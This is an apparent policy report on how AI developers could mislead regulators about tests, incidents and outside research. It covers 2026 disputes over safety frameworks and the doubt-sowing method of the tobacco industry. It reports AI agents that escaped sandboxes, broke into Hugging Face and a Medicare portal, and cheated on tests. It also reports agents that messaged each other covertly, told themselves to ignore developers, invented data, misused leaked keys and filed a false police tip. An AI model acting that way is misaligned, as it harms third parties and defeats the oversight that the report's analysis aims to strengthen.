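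Anthropic announced this change, so it did not deceive anyone. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. A change would be deceptive if staff lowered the pass mark after a bad result and then told the regulator that the model had met the standard they had planned from the start. A regulator could check for this by comparing the date of the new mark with the date of the first result. Karnofsky's remark still matters because it is an insider's description of why staff might avoid finding a high score if it would force their company to stop work.

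### Which results appear, and in what words

A developer can publish an accurate but very misleading result by choosing from enough runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, and its testers run five batches of ten attempts each. The chance that the model fails every attempt in at least one batch is about 43%. If that happens, the developer can truthfully report that the model failed ten times out of ten and omit the other four batches.

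Testers also discard runs for good reasons, such as when the practice network crashes. A log that recorded each run before anyone knew the score, along with the reason for discarding it, would help a regulator tell legitimate discards from misleading ones. If staff threw out only the runs in which the model did well, a technical explanation would be hard to believe.

A developer can also report every test but describe some results in words instead of giving the numbers. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote only that the model performed generally better than Sonnet 3.7 on three practice networks. Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, so the new model may have been quite capable, but readers could not tell how capable. Anthropic may have seen no need for the exact figures, or may have had security reasons for withholding them. A regulator could ask for the figures in confidence,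 and would learn more from a refusal than from the original omission.

Summaries can mislead even when the full results are available. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but gives little support to the claim that it can reason like a graduate, because the test covers only those three sciences and one question format.

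Salaudeen and colleagues focus mainly on companies that overstate what their models can do. In a safety report, a developer has an incentive to understate it, by turning "the model failed most of these 100 exercises" into "the model cannot carry out serious network attacks". The second claim also requires evidence that the exercises resemble real networks, that they cover the main kinds of attack, and that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

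Companies may overstate their results intentionally or unintentionally. People who write summaries often lose qualifications by accident, and earlier drafts might show whether this happened. If the engineers wrote that the tests were too easy to be informative, and an editor removed the sentence because it might worry the regulator, the editor was trying to mislead. For models in critical fields such as healthcare, Salaudeen and colleagues want developers to state before deployment which claims their tests are meant to support, and why the tests are valid evidence for those claims. This would make it harder to broaden a claim later.

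### What outside testers may see and say

Outside testers can correct many of these problems, but the developer often decides which version they test, for how long, what they may investigate and what they may publish. Suppose the invented developer gives a tester three days with a version that refuses most dangerous requests, then tells the regulator that independent experts found no serious danger. The statement would be accurate, but the regulator would probably assume the test was more thorough.

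Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that almost no developer had secured a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish. One comment on Anthropic was that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". A tester that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its findings, though payment doesn't show that it has done so, since testers need money to do the work.

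In 2026, some critics accused the leading developers of controlling both the scope of outside evaluations and how the public hears about the results. One of their objections concerns version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires Anthropic to obtain a full external review of a risk report if, among other conditions, it has "significantly redacted" the report. The critics say Anthropic itself judges whether it has done so. They want testers to refuse any work in which the developer sets the scope without publishing the limits.

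The critics argue more from incentives than from examples of suppressed findings. They also acknowledge that developers who invite outsiders and publish long reports give critics the most material, so heavy public pressure could lead companies to publish less.

Developers do have reasons to limit testers, since a tester with unrestricted access could reveal how to defeat the safeguards or leak a valuable model. To judge a particular restriction, a regulator could look at when the company imposed it. A limit in the original contract that protects specific security details is easy to defend, but one that the company added after the tester found something is much more suspicious, particularly if it covers little besides that finding.

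### How outside reviewers graded the developers

The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest of these reviews. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents. It also sent a 35-question survey to all nine developers, and five answered. Reviewers who knew an area gave each developer a letter grade in it, and the institute averaged the grades. The areas closest to safety evaluations are risk assessment, which covers the tests themselves, and safety frameworks.

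| Developer | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D- | D |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The grades are poor measures of honesty. The institute acknowledges that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume their official reports were truthful. A developer could therefore have received a good grade by convincingly falsifying its test results, or failed despite careful testing because it published nothing. Four of the five lowest-ranked companies overall did not answer the survey, so their grades partly reflect their failure to respond.

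The seven reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The evidence predates OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. The index does show how little a reader can learn from developers' documents. Even the three companies with the best grades for risk assessment got only a C+.

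### Complaints that developers broke their own frameworks

When a developer publishes a safety framework, outsiders can compare what the developer promised with what it did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

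The Midas Project made its first allegation under the law in February 2026, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the model as the first launch that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but took the precaution of "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project alleged that these safeguards should have included protection against misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions), and that OpenAI did not appear to have put it in place.

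OpenAI denied the allegation. As reported by Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the extra protection only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. (Encode's president was one of the seven reviewers for the *AI Safety Index*, so these two sources of criticism are not entirely separate.)

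Both sides' accounts leave room for an honest disagreement about what the framework required. OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the system card, which counts against concealment. But Gallagher points out that the introduction mentions the safeguards without qualification, while the admission that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard comes on page 29. A regulator that read only the introduction could easily have concluded that the safeguards met the standard. Showing deception would require evidence that OpenAI's staff privately thought the framework required the missing protection.

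The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding has become public. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models in large-scale internal use.

In September, The Midas Project made a further allegation, reported in Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to rate every new model from one to three on each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project said OpenAI had published no such ratings for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September,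 according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026).

OpenAI again said that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explained how its practices fitted regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

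Anyone can see that the ratings are missing, so their absence alone is weak evidence of deception. If OpenAI never made the ratings, it may have broken its promise, but it had no result to hide. It would be more serious if OpenAI had rated a model's risk of loss of control as high and kept the rating to itself.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher criticises the framework as much thinner than the policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. If that is right, Anthropic could drop a promise in the policy without breaking the law, and a regulator that confused the two documents would overestimate what the company was legally required to do.

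California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. A regulator could not have learned about these testing conditions from the test scores. The state's two claims fall under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a ruling may not settle The Midas Project's allegations under SB 53.

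OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The Attorney General's office says the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), while Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively and would continue to share information. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

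## How could a developer mislead a regulator about incidents, and what does the record of 2026 show?

If a regulator doubts a developer's account of an incident, it can't ask for a rerun, as it could with a test. The evidence is the developer's logs and any traces the model left on other people's systems. If the owners of those systems notice nothing, the developer controls all the evidence.

### How an incident can disappear or shrink

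In its second test run, the invented developer's model reached a real server outside the test environment. The authority might never learn of this because nobody at the company reads the log. A model under test writes far more than its testers can read, so somebody has to decide to search the records. A company that never searches can honestly report that it knows of no incidents. The company would be deceiving the authority if its managers stopped a search because they feared what it would find, then assured the authority that the company had looked and found nothing.

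Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered a break-in at an Australian government website during a review of billions of past runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Both companies searched and reported what they found, which is evidence against wilful blindness. A developer that has reported nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked.

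Staff who do read the log could class the contact with the server as a fault in the test set-up, too minor to report. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company said it did not consider any of this a breach, as Mother Jones reported. That may be right, since an agent can use a public website oddly without breaking into it. An outsider would need to see the agents' requests to check whether the agents had tried to get past a restriction. Outsiders can at least dispute OpenAI's classification because the company disclosed the events, which they could not do if a company had decided the events were too minor to report.

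A developer could also delay reporting the contact until it has released the model or closed a deal. Honest companies delay too, because they need time to work out what happened and because the victim may want to fix a weakness before criminals hear of it. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked, but said it had to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs" and work with the organisations affected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*.

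A developer can word a report to make an incident look less serious. The invented developer might write that its model "sent an unexpected request to an external address" and leave out that the model then opened files there. Descriptions can also differ sharply without either side hiding anything. In October, Anthropic reported that its models had, among other things, submitted forms they should not have on government websites. It wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety, called the same events "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions could be fair, since Anthropic was describing the consequences and the White House the conduct.

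Finally, a developer could publish a list of harmless oddities and withhold the one event that would prompt an investigation. Every item would be true, and readers would tend to assume that a company so open about minor incidents was not hiding a serious one. A regulator can guard against this by asking whether the list includes every incident the company knows about, because a false "yes" would be much easier to prove deceptive than an omission.

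### The incidents and their dates

The table lists seven incidents in chronological order. A dash marks a date that the table's sources do not give.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party or authority was told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model breaches a fourth organisation | January | August | — | By 10 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Late July | — | 30 July |
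| Google's Gemini test | May | — | — | By late September |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected the attack itself | 16 July; OpenAI's role by 23 July |
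| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and from Fortune's coverage. Google's entry has too little detail to judge how the company handled its case. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* mentions Google's disclosure only in passing.

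In the two cases with the most complete dates, the developer took longer to notice the incident than to report it. OpenAI's security team recorded its agent's breach of the Medicare portal 54 days after it happened, and OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 29 days later, a total of 83 days in Australian time. (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands* gives 84, probably because the breach took place on 18 June in the United States.) The public found out 14 days after the email. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip and nine more to tell the police. It took about seven months to discover the January breach.

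Developers can notice incidents much faster when they monitor a model while it runs. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got round network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The long gaps in the table are therefore partly a result of how closely the companies were monitoring their models.

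The Hugging Face attack was the exception, because the victim noticed it first. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, though it could have tried to hide its part in it. In the Medicare and police cases, the developer found the incident and told the affected body. The developer therefore controlled the information, and might never have been caught if it had stayed silent.

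### How the companies explain what happened

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems with stolen credentials. OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on completing the test and were looking for the test's solutions. It later reported that it had accidentally trained them to cheat and to communicate with each other, and that they had been leaving each other messages since May.

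METR's August report described the motive somewhat differently. According to the report, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. A company can make this kind of mistake in good faith, particularly in the first days. OpenAI also gave METR the access that led to the correction, which a company trying to protect a false story would have had good reason to refuse.

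*A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced all four of its breaches to one testing partner's mistake. Such an explanation can shift attention from the model to a contractor. But Anthropic also published unflattering findings about its models' behaviour. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, these included "biased reasoning", meaning that the models read the evidence selectively to justify what they were doing.

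The false police tip came from an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks and performed them on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company acknowledged in its own report, described in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, that it had not ruled out forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description near the scene. The message went to spam and never reached the investigators.

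Philadelphia police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Nine days is a fairly short time to investigate and notify, so most of the complaint concerns Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic did not name the outside bodies in its report, at the request of some of them, but the police had identified themselves that morning.

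*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the State Department processed none of the 20 visa applications, and that an official said the model had not compromised the department's systems.

### What OpenAI told Australia

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

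OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours later. They spent the following days confirming that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office learned of the weakness nine days after the email arrived, so the Australian government itself caused some of the delay in informing ministers.

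The email was about a "security vulnerability", a term that fits an ordinary tip about a software flaw. Further down, OpenAI said that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions and had used it to read internal files. It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and it offered a briefing. A careful reader would have understood that OpenAI's model had broken in. OpenAI probably wouldn't have included this if it wanted to conceal the breach, but it might have sent a similar email if it wanted to be able to say it had given notice while attracting as little attention as possible. Internal messages about the choice of address and wording could show whether that was its aim.

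Some of those messages may be written partly with a chatbot. At an Australian parliamentary committee hearing on 6 October, a member asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, whether staff had used AI to draft the email. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, Guardian Australia reported days later that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed the final text. Kwon's answer was apparently wrong, but he had told the committee he was unsure, so it is poor evidence that he intended to mislead.

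A meeting on 1 September is harder to judge. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, at least 20 days after the security team had recorded the breach and nine days before OpenAI sent the email. The breach did not come up. Altman was concealing it if he knew about it and kept quiet so that Marles would go on believing nothing had happened, but not if the security team had yet to tell anyone else. OpenAI could show whether he knew by saying when it first briefed him.

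OpenAI has said that the breach was unintentional and that the company learned of it only in August, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Kwon apologised at the hearing and outlined new internal measures. He also conceded that OpenAI should have told the affected parties much sooner, though this is not an admission of deception.

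### OpenAI's disclosure policy and its first six cases

On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had made the episode public the day before. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI promised a policy on reporting such behaviour and published one on 16 September.

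Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that, under the policy, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, will take longer. Security concerns or legal obligations can also delay the release of details. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

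OpenAI published six cases with the policy, the earliest from October 2025. All of them involved unreleased research models or training runs, as Constantin (2026), in *Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reported:

- A model added instructions to 27 of the summaries it wrote for its own later use. Some told it to ignore the developer's messages.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
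- A model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked access keys and used one while looking for earnings figures. It made the figures up when it still could not find them.
- On two occasions, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models in supposedly separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through an internal software store.
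- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

These disclosures are useful because outsiders had little chance of discovering most of the behaviour. But OpenAI left out the Medicare breach, which it had known about for at least 35 days. The public learned of the breach from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, eight days after the disclosures. On its face, this fits the pattern of publishing smaller cases while holding back a larger one.

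Some of the silence has a good explanation. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal only on 15 September, so an announcement the next day could have helped other attackers. The released messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would go public before they were ready. Neither reason explains the 29 days before OpenAI contacted the agency, because the agency could not repair a weakness it did not know about.

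The new policy might not have made that contact any faster. OpenAI sets deadlines for publication but not for telling victims, and its longest and least definite timetable covers cases with third parties. If the 12-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August. But the breach was a complex case involving a foreign government, so OpenAI would probably have had no fixed deadline.

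OpenAI also decides which timetable applies to a case, and an overruled employee can appeal only within the company. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company had adopted the policy voluntarily because the industry had no common standard. He hoped the policy would inform future regulation.

More disclosures followed within ten days. OpenAI confirmed 53 instances in which images from ChatGPT users had ended up on image-hosting sites. These resemble the uploads among the first six cases, but it isn't clear whether the two disclosures overlap. A regulator could ask OpenAI when it learned of the 53, because the earlier description was too narrow if staff already had that number on 16 September. If they instead found the images by following up the earlier cases, the policy was working.

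### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The report relies on unnamed sources, who said that most of the results were not public and had caused no known harm. In some incidents, models escaped test environments, hijacked websites or set up message boards, but many incidents were failed attempts.

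The number is less surprising given how much testing the companies do. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. Anthropic had designed those tests to make the task impossible without escaping, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

The total is therefore weak evidence that companies are hiding serious harm. It does show how much discretion they have, because they must decide which of tens of thousands of events to report. A company could more easily hide one real break-in among thousands of harmless attempts. To check these decisions, an authority would need to know how the company ranks incidents by severity and be able to inspect a sample of those it ranked lowest.

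### What the authorities have concluded

In the public record described here, no authority has found that a developer deceived it about any of the seven incidents. Australia's response has gone furthest. Prime Minister Albanese first said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). On 10 November, his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory incident reporting and a possible offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

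The agent had broken no current law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This doesn't clear OpenAI of concealment, since someone could still have delayed the news on purpose even if the breach was not a crime. The documents released in November mostly record how Australian officials responded, not what OpenAI's staff wrote to each other.

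American authorities have criticised Anthropic's delays but have not accused it of lying. The Super Intelligence Force warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but specified no penalty.

Several cases about the Hugging Face attack remain open. California's lawsuit, which OpenAI disputes, comes closest to alleging deception because it concerns the company's public assurances about its testing. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has also sued over the attack, and OpenAI calls that lawsuit "completely without merit". Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, according to Axios, and an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Neither report described any findings.

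### Could the companies simply have got used to warnings?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that does not involve deceit. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen for years that hot gas was eroding the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each flight that returned safely made the erosion look more acceptable, until those who wanted to postpone a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The managers who approved *Challenger*'s last launch believed it was safe.

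Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this drift and argue that all four are present in AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success creates false confidence. Information gets stuck in one part of an organisation, which they call structural secrecy. Outside oversight loses its independence, as when Boeing's own employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

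This could explain some of what happened in 2026. If OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving each other messages in May and nothing bad followed, they might have come to regard the messages as a quirk. But if nobody noticed the messages before July, staff could not have grown used to them, and OpenAI instead had a monitoring problem. Chen attributed the incidents partly to insufficient security controls, which fits that simpler explanation at least as well.

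Normalisation is also a poor explanation for the month between OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach and its email. By 12 August, the Hugging Face attack had been in the news for weeks and OpenAI was searching its records for misbehaviour, so its staff had good reason to take a break-in at a government website seriously. Structural secrecy is more plausible. The security team may have logged the breach among many other findings, with no clear rule about who should tell Australia or the chief executive. However, the dates are also consistent with deliberate delay.

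The general argument that normalisation happens in AI companies rests mostly on analogy. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters that investigators had documented exhaustively, and acknowledge that these show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Their evidence from inside AI companies is thinner and includes public complaints by safety researchers who resigned.

Internal messages could help a regulator tell deception from habit. Staff who have got used to a warning describe it to each other as routine, much as they do in the official report, while those who are deceiving the regulator treat it as more serious in private than the report suggests. Both can happen in one company. An engineer might write a bland note about an event that no longer seems strange to him, and a manager who understands its importance might forward the note because it is bland.

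The distinction also affects what a penalty can achieve. A fine for false reporting gives the manager a reason to stop, but it does little to change the engineer's report, because he believes what he wrote. Barkett and colleagues therefore doubt that new rules would be enough on their own. They want safety staff to be able to halt a release without being overruled by the managers under pressure to ship it, and they want developers to answer every formal safety objection in writing. Those answers would also leave a dated record of who knew about a problem and what they thought of it.

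## How could a developer sow doubt about what outsiders find?

A developer sows doubt, in Meyer and Choo's sense, when it tries to persuade a regulator that outsiders' evidence of danger is too weak to act on, while privately thinking the evidence is sound. This is hard to recognise because honest scientists question each other's evidence all the time, in much the same words.

### The tobacco industry's method

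In December 1952, *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, published "Cancer by the Carton". About six months later, doctors at the Sloan-Kettering hospital completed a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) draws mainly on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway to describe how the tobacco industry responded. The heads of six tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and agreed in December 1953 to fight the scientific evidence with science of their own. In 1954 they put a prominent geneticist in charge of their new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

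The committee first contested the findings. It emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest in a pamphlet it sent to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

The industry also funded rival studies and published the results only if they suited it. Some of the science it paid for was good. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. This gave cigarette makers another cause of the disease to point to.

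Tobacco companies also supported organisations that called for more studies, which gave the impression that scientists still disagreed, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who in 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, told Congress to take no action "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence".

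A company can also attack the researchers, which takes less work than attacking their findings. To refute the mouse study, the industry would have had to find a fault in it or repeat it, but it could have called the researchers alarmists with just a press release.

One tobacco executive said, "Doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets that smoking might be hazardous. The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. It is hard to say how much their campaign to sow doubt delayed regulation. Weatherall and colleagues point out that doctors and legislators smoked too, and that the industry gave politicians a lot of money.

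In a report that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in September 2024, Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco case to argue that the companies that know most about a product's dangers need an independent check. They say they are not attributing the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers, and the difference in evidence is a good reason for that caution. By 1954, one study had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, whereas in 2025 Bommasani and colleagues still described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking and on loss of control as growing but unclear. A developer that doubted those risks could therefore easily have been sincere. The break-ins of 2026 have made it much harder to doubt sincerely that AI agents can attack real systems.

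### How true results can mislead

A company can spread doubt without saying anything false about a study. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer simulation to find out how far genuine results can mislead. It has two options, A and B, such as an old and a new medical treatment. Everyone in the simulation knows that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds slightly more often, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A.

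Each scientist has a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely he thinks it is that B is better. In every round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times. All the scientists then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to revise their credences based on their own results and those of the colleagues in their network. Policymakers run no trials but listen to some of the scientists, and they start out doubting that B is better. A propagandist sees every scientist's results, can speak to every policymaker, and wants them to choose A.

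If B succeeds 60% of the time and each study consists of ten trials, the probability of exactly *i* successes is C(10, *i*) × 0.6^*i* × 0.4^(10−*i*), where C(10, *i*) is the number of ways to arrange *i* successes among ten trials. Summing this over *i* from 0 to 4 gives 0.166. So by chance, B will succeed less than half the time in about 17% of studies.

If the scientists run 100 such studies, about 17 will make B look worse than A. A policymaker who reads all 100 will see B succeed about 60% of the time, while one who reads only those 17 will see it succeed about 36% of the time, even though all the results are genuine.

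A policymaker who also hears from honest scientists can still end up further from the truth. Say she starts with a credence of 25% that B is better, succeeding 60% of the time, and the only alternative is that it succeeds 40% of the time. A study with six successes in ten is 2.25 times as likely if B is better, so it raises her credence to 43%. A study with four successes in ten is 2.25 times as likely if B is worse. If the propagandist sends her two of those, the first lowers her credence to 25% and the second lowers it to 13%.

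Weatherall and colleagues modelled two strategies a propagandist could use. In selective sharing, he passes on other people's studies without running his own. In biased production, he runs his own studies and publishes only those that favour A. With selective sharing, in many settings the scientists became nearly certain that B was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that A was.

### How the size and number of studies matter

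Larger studies protect policymakers because they give misleading results less often. If B succeeds 60% of the time, the share of studies in which it succeeds less than half the time falls from 17% with ten trials per study to about 6% with 50 and under 2% with 100. A propagandist who runs his own studies should therefore make them as small as others will accept. Suppose he has the money for 1,000 trials. A single study of that size will almost certainly favour B, leaving him nothing to publish, but if he counts each trial as a separate study, he can publish about 400 failures and leave out the 600 successes.

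Having more independent scientists always helps if the propagandist runs his own studies, because their results dilute his, but it can make things worse if he only shares other people's work. A policymaker with time to listen to ten scientists still hears from only ten when the field grows from 20 to 50, while the propagandist has more misleading studies to choose from. With a fixed research budget, policymakers do better if scientists run a few large studies than if they run many small ones. In both cases, it helps if each policymaker listens to more of the scientists.

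A long scientific debate can also help the propagandist. In each round, the scientists move policymakers towards the truth and the propagandist moves them away from it. If the propagandist has more influence, policymakers become more mistaken with every round. A call for more research could therefore have helped the tobacco industry even if all the new research was honest.

Journalists can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. From 1949 to 1987, US broadcasters had to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random.

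Companies can also influence results by choosing whom to fund. For example, drug companies funded scientists who measured whether a class of heart medicines reduced irregular heartbeats. The drugs did, but scientists who counted deaths later found that the drugs were increasing them. An AI developer could similarly fund outside testers who give a model only one attempt at each task, which tends to produce low scores. The testers might sincerely prefer that method, and the developer wouldn't have to alter their results.

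The simulation shows that selection can mislead people. It doesn't by itself show that selection misled them about smoking, but Weatherall and colleagues combine it with the historical record to argue that it probably played a large part. The simulated policymakers are also easier to fool than a competent regulator, because they take the propagandist's evidence at face value and can count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became less effective. A regulator can also ask the company how many studies it chose from.

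### Demands for more evidence about AI

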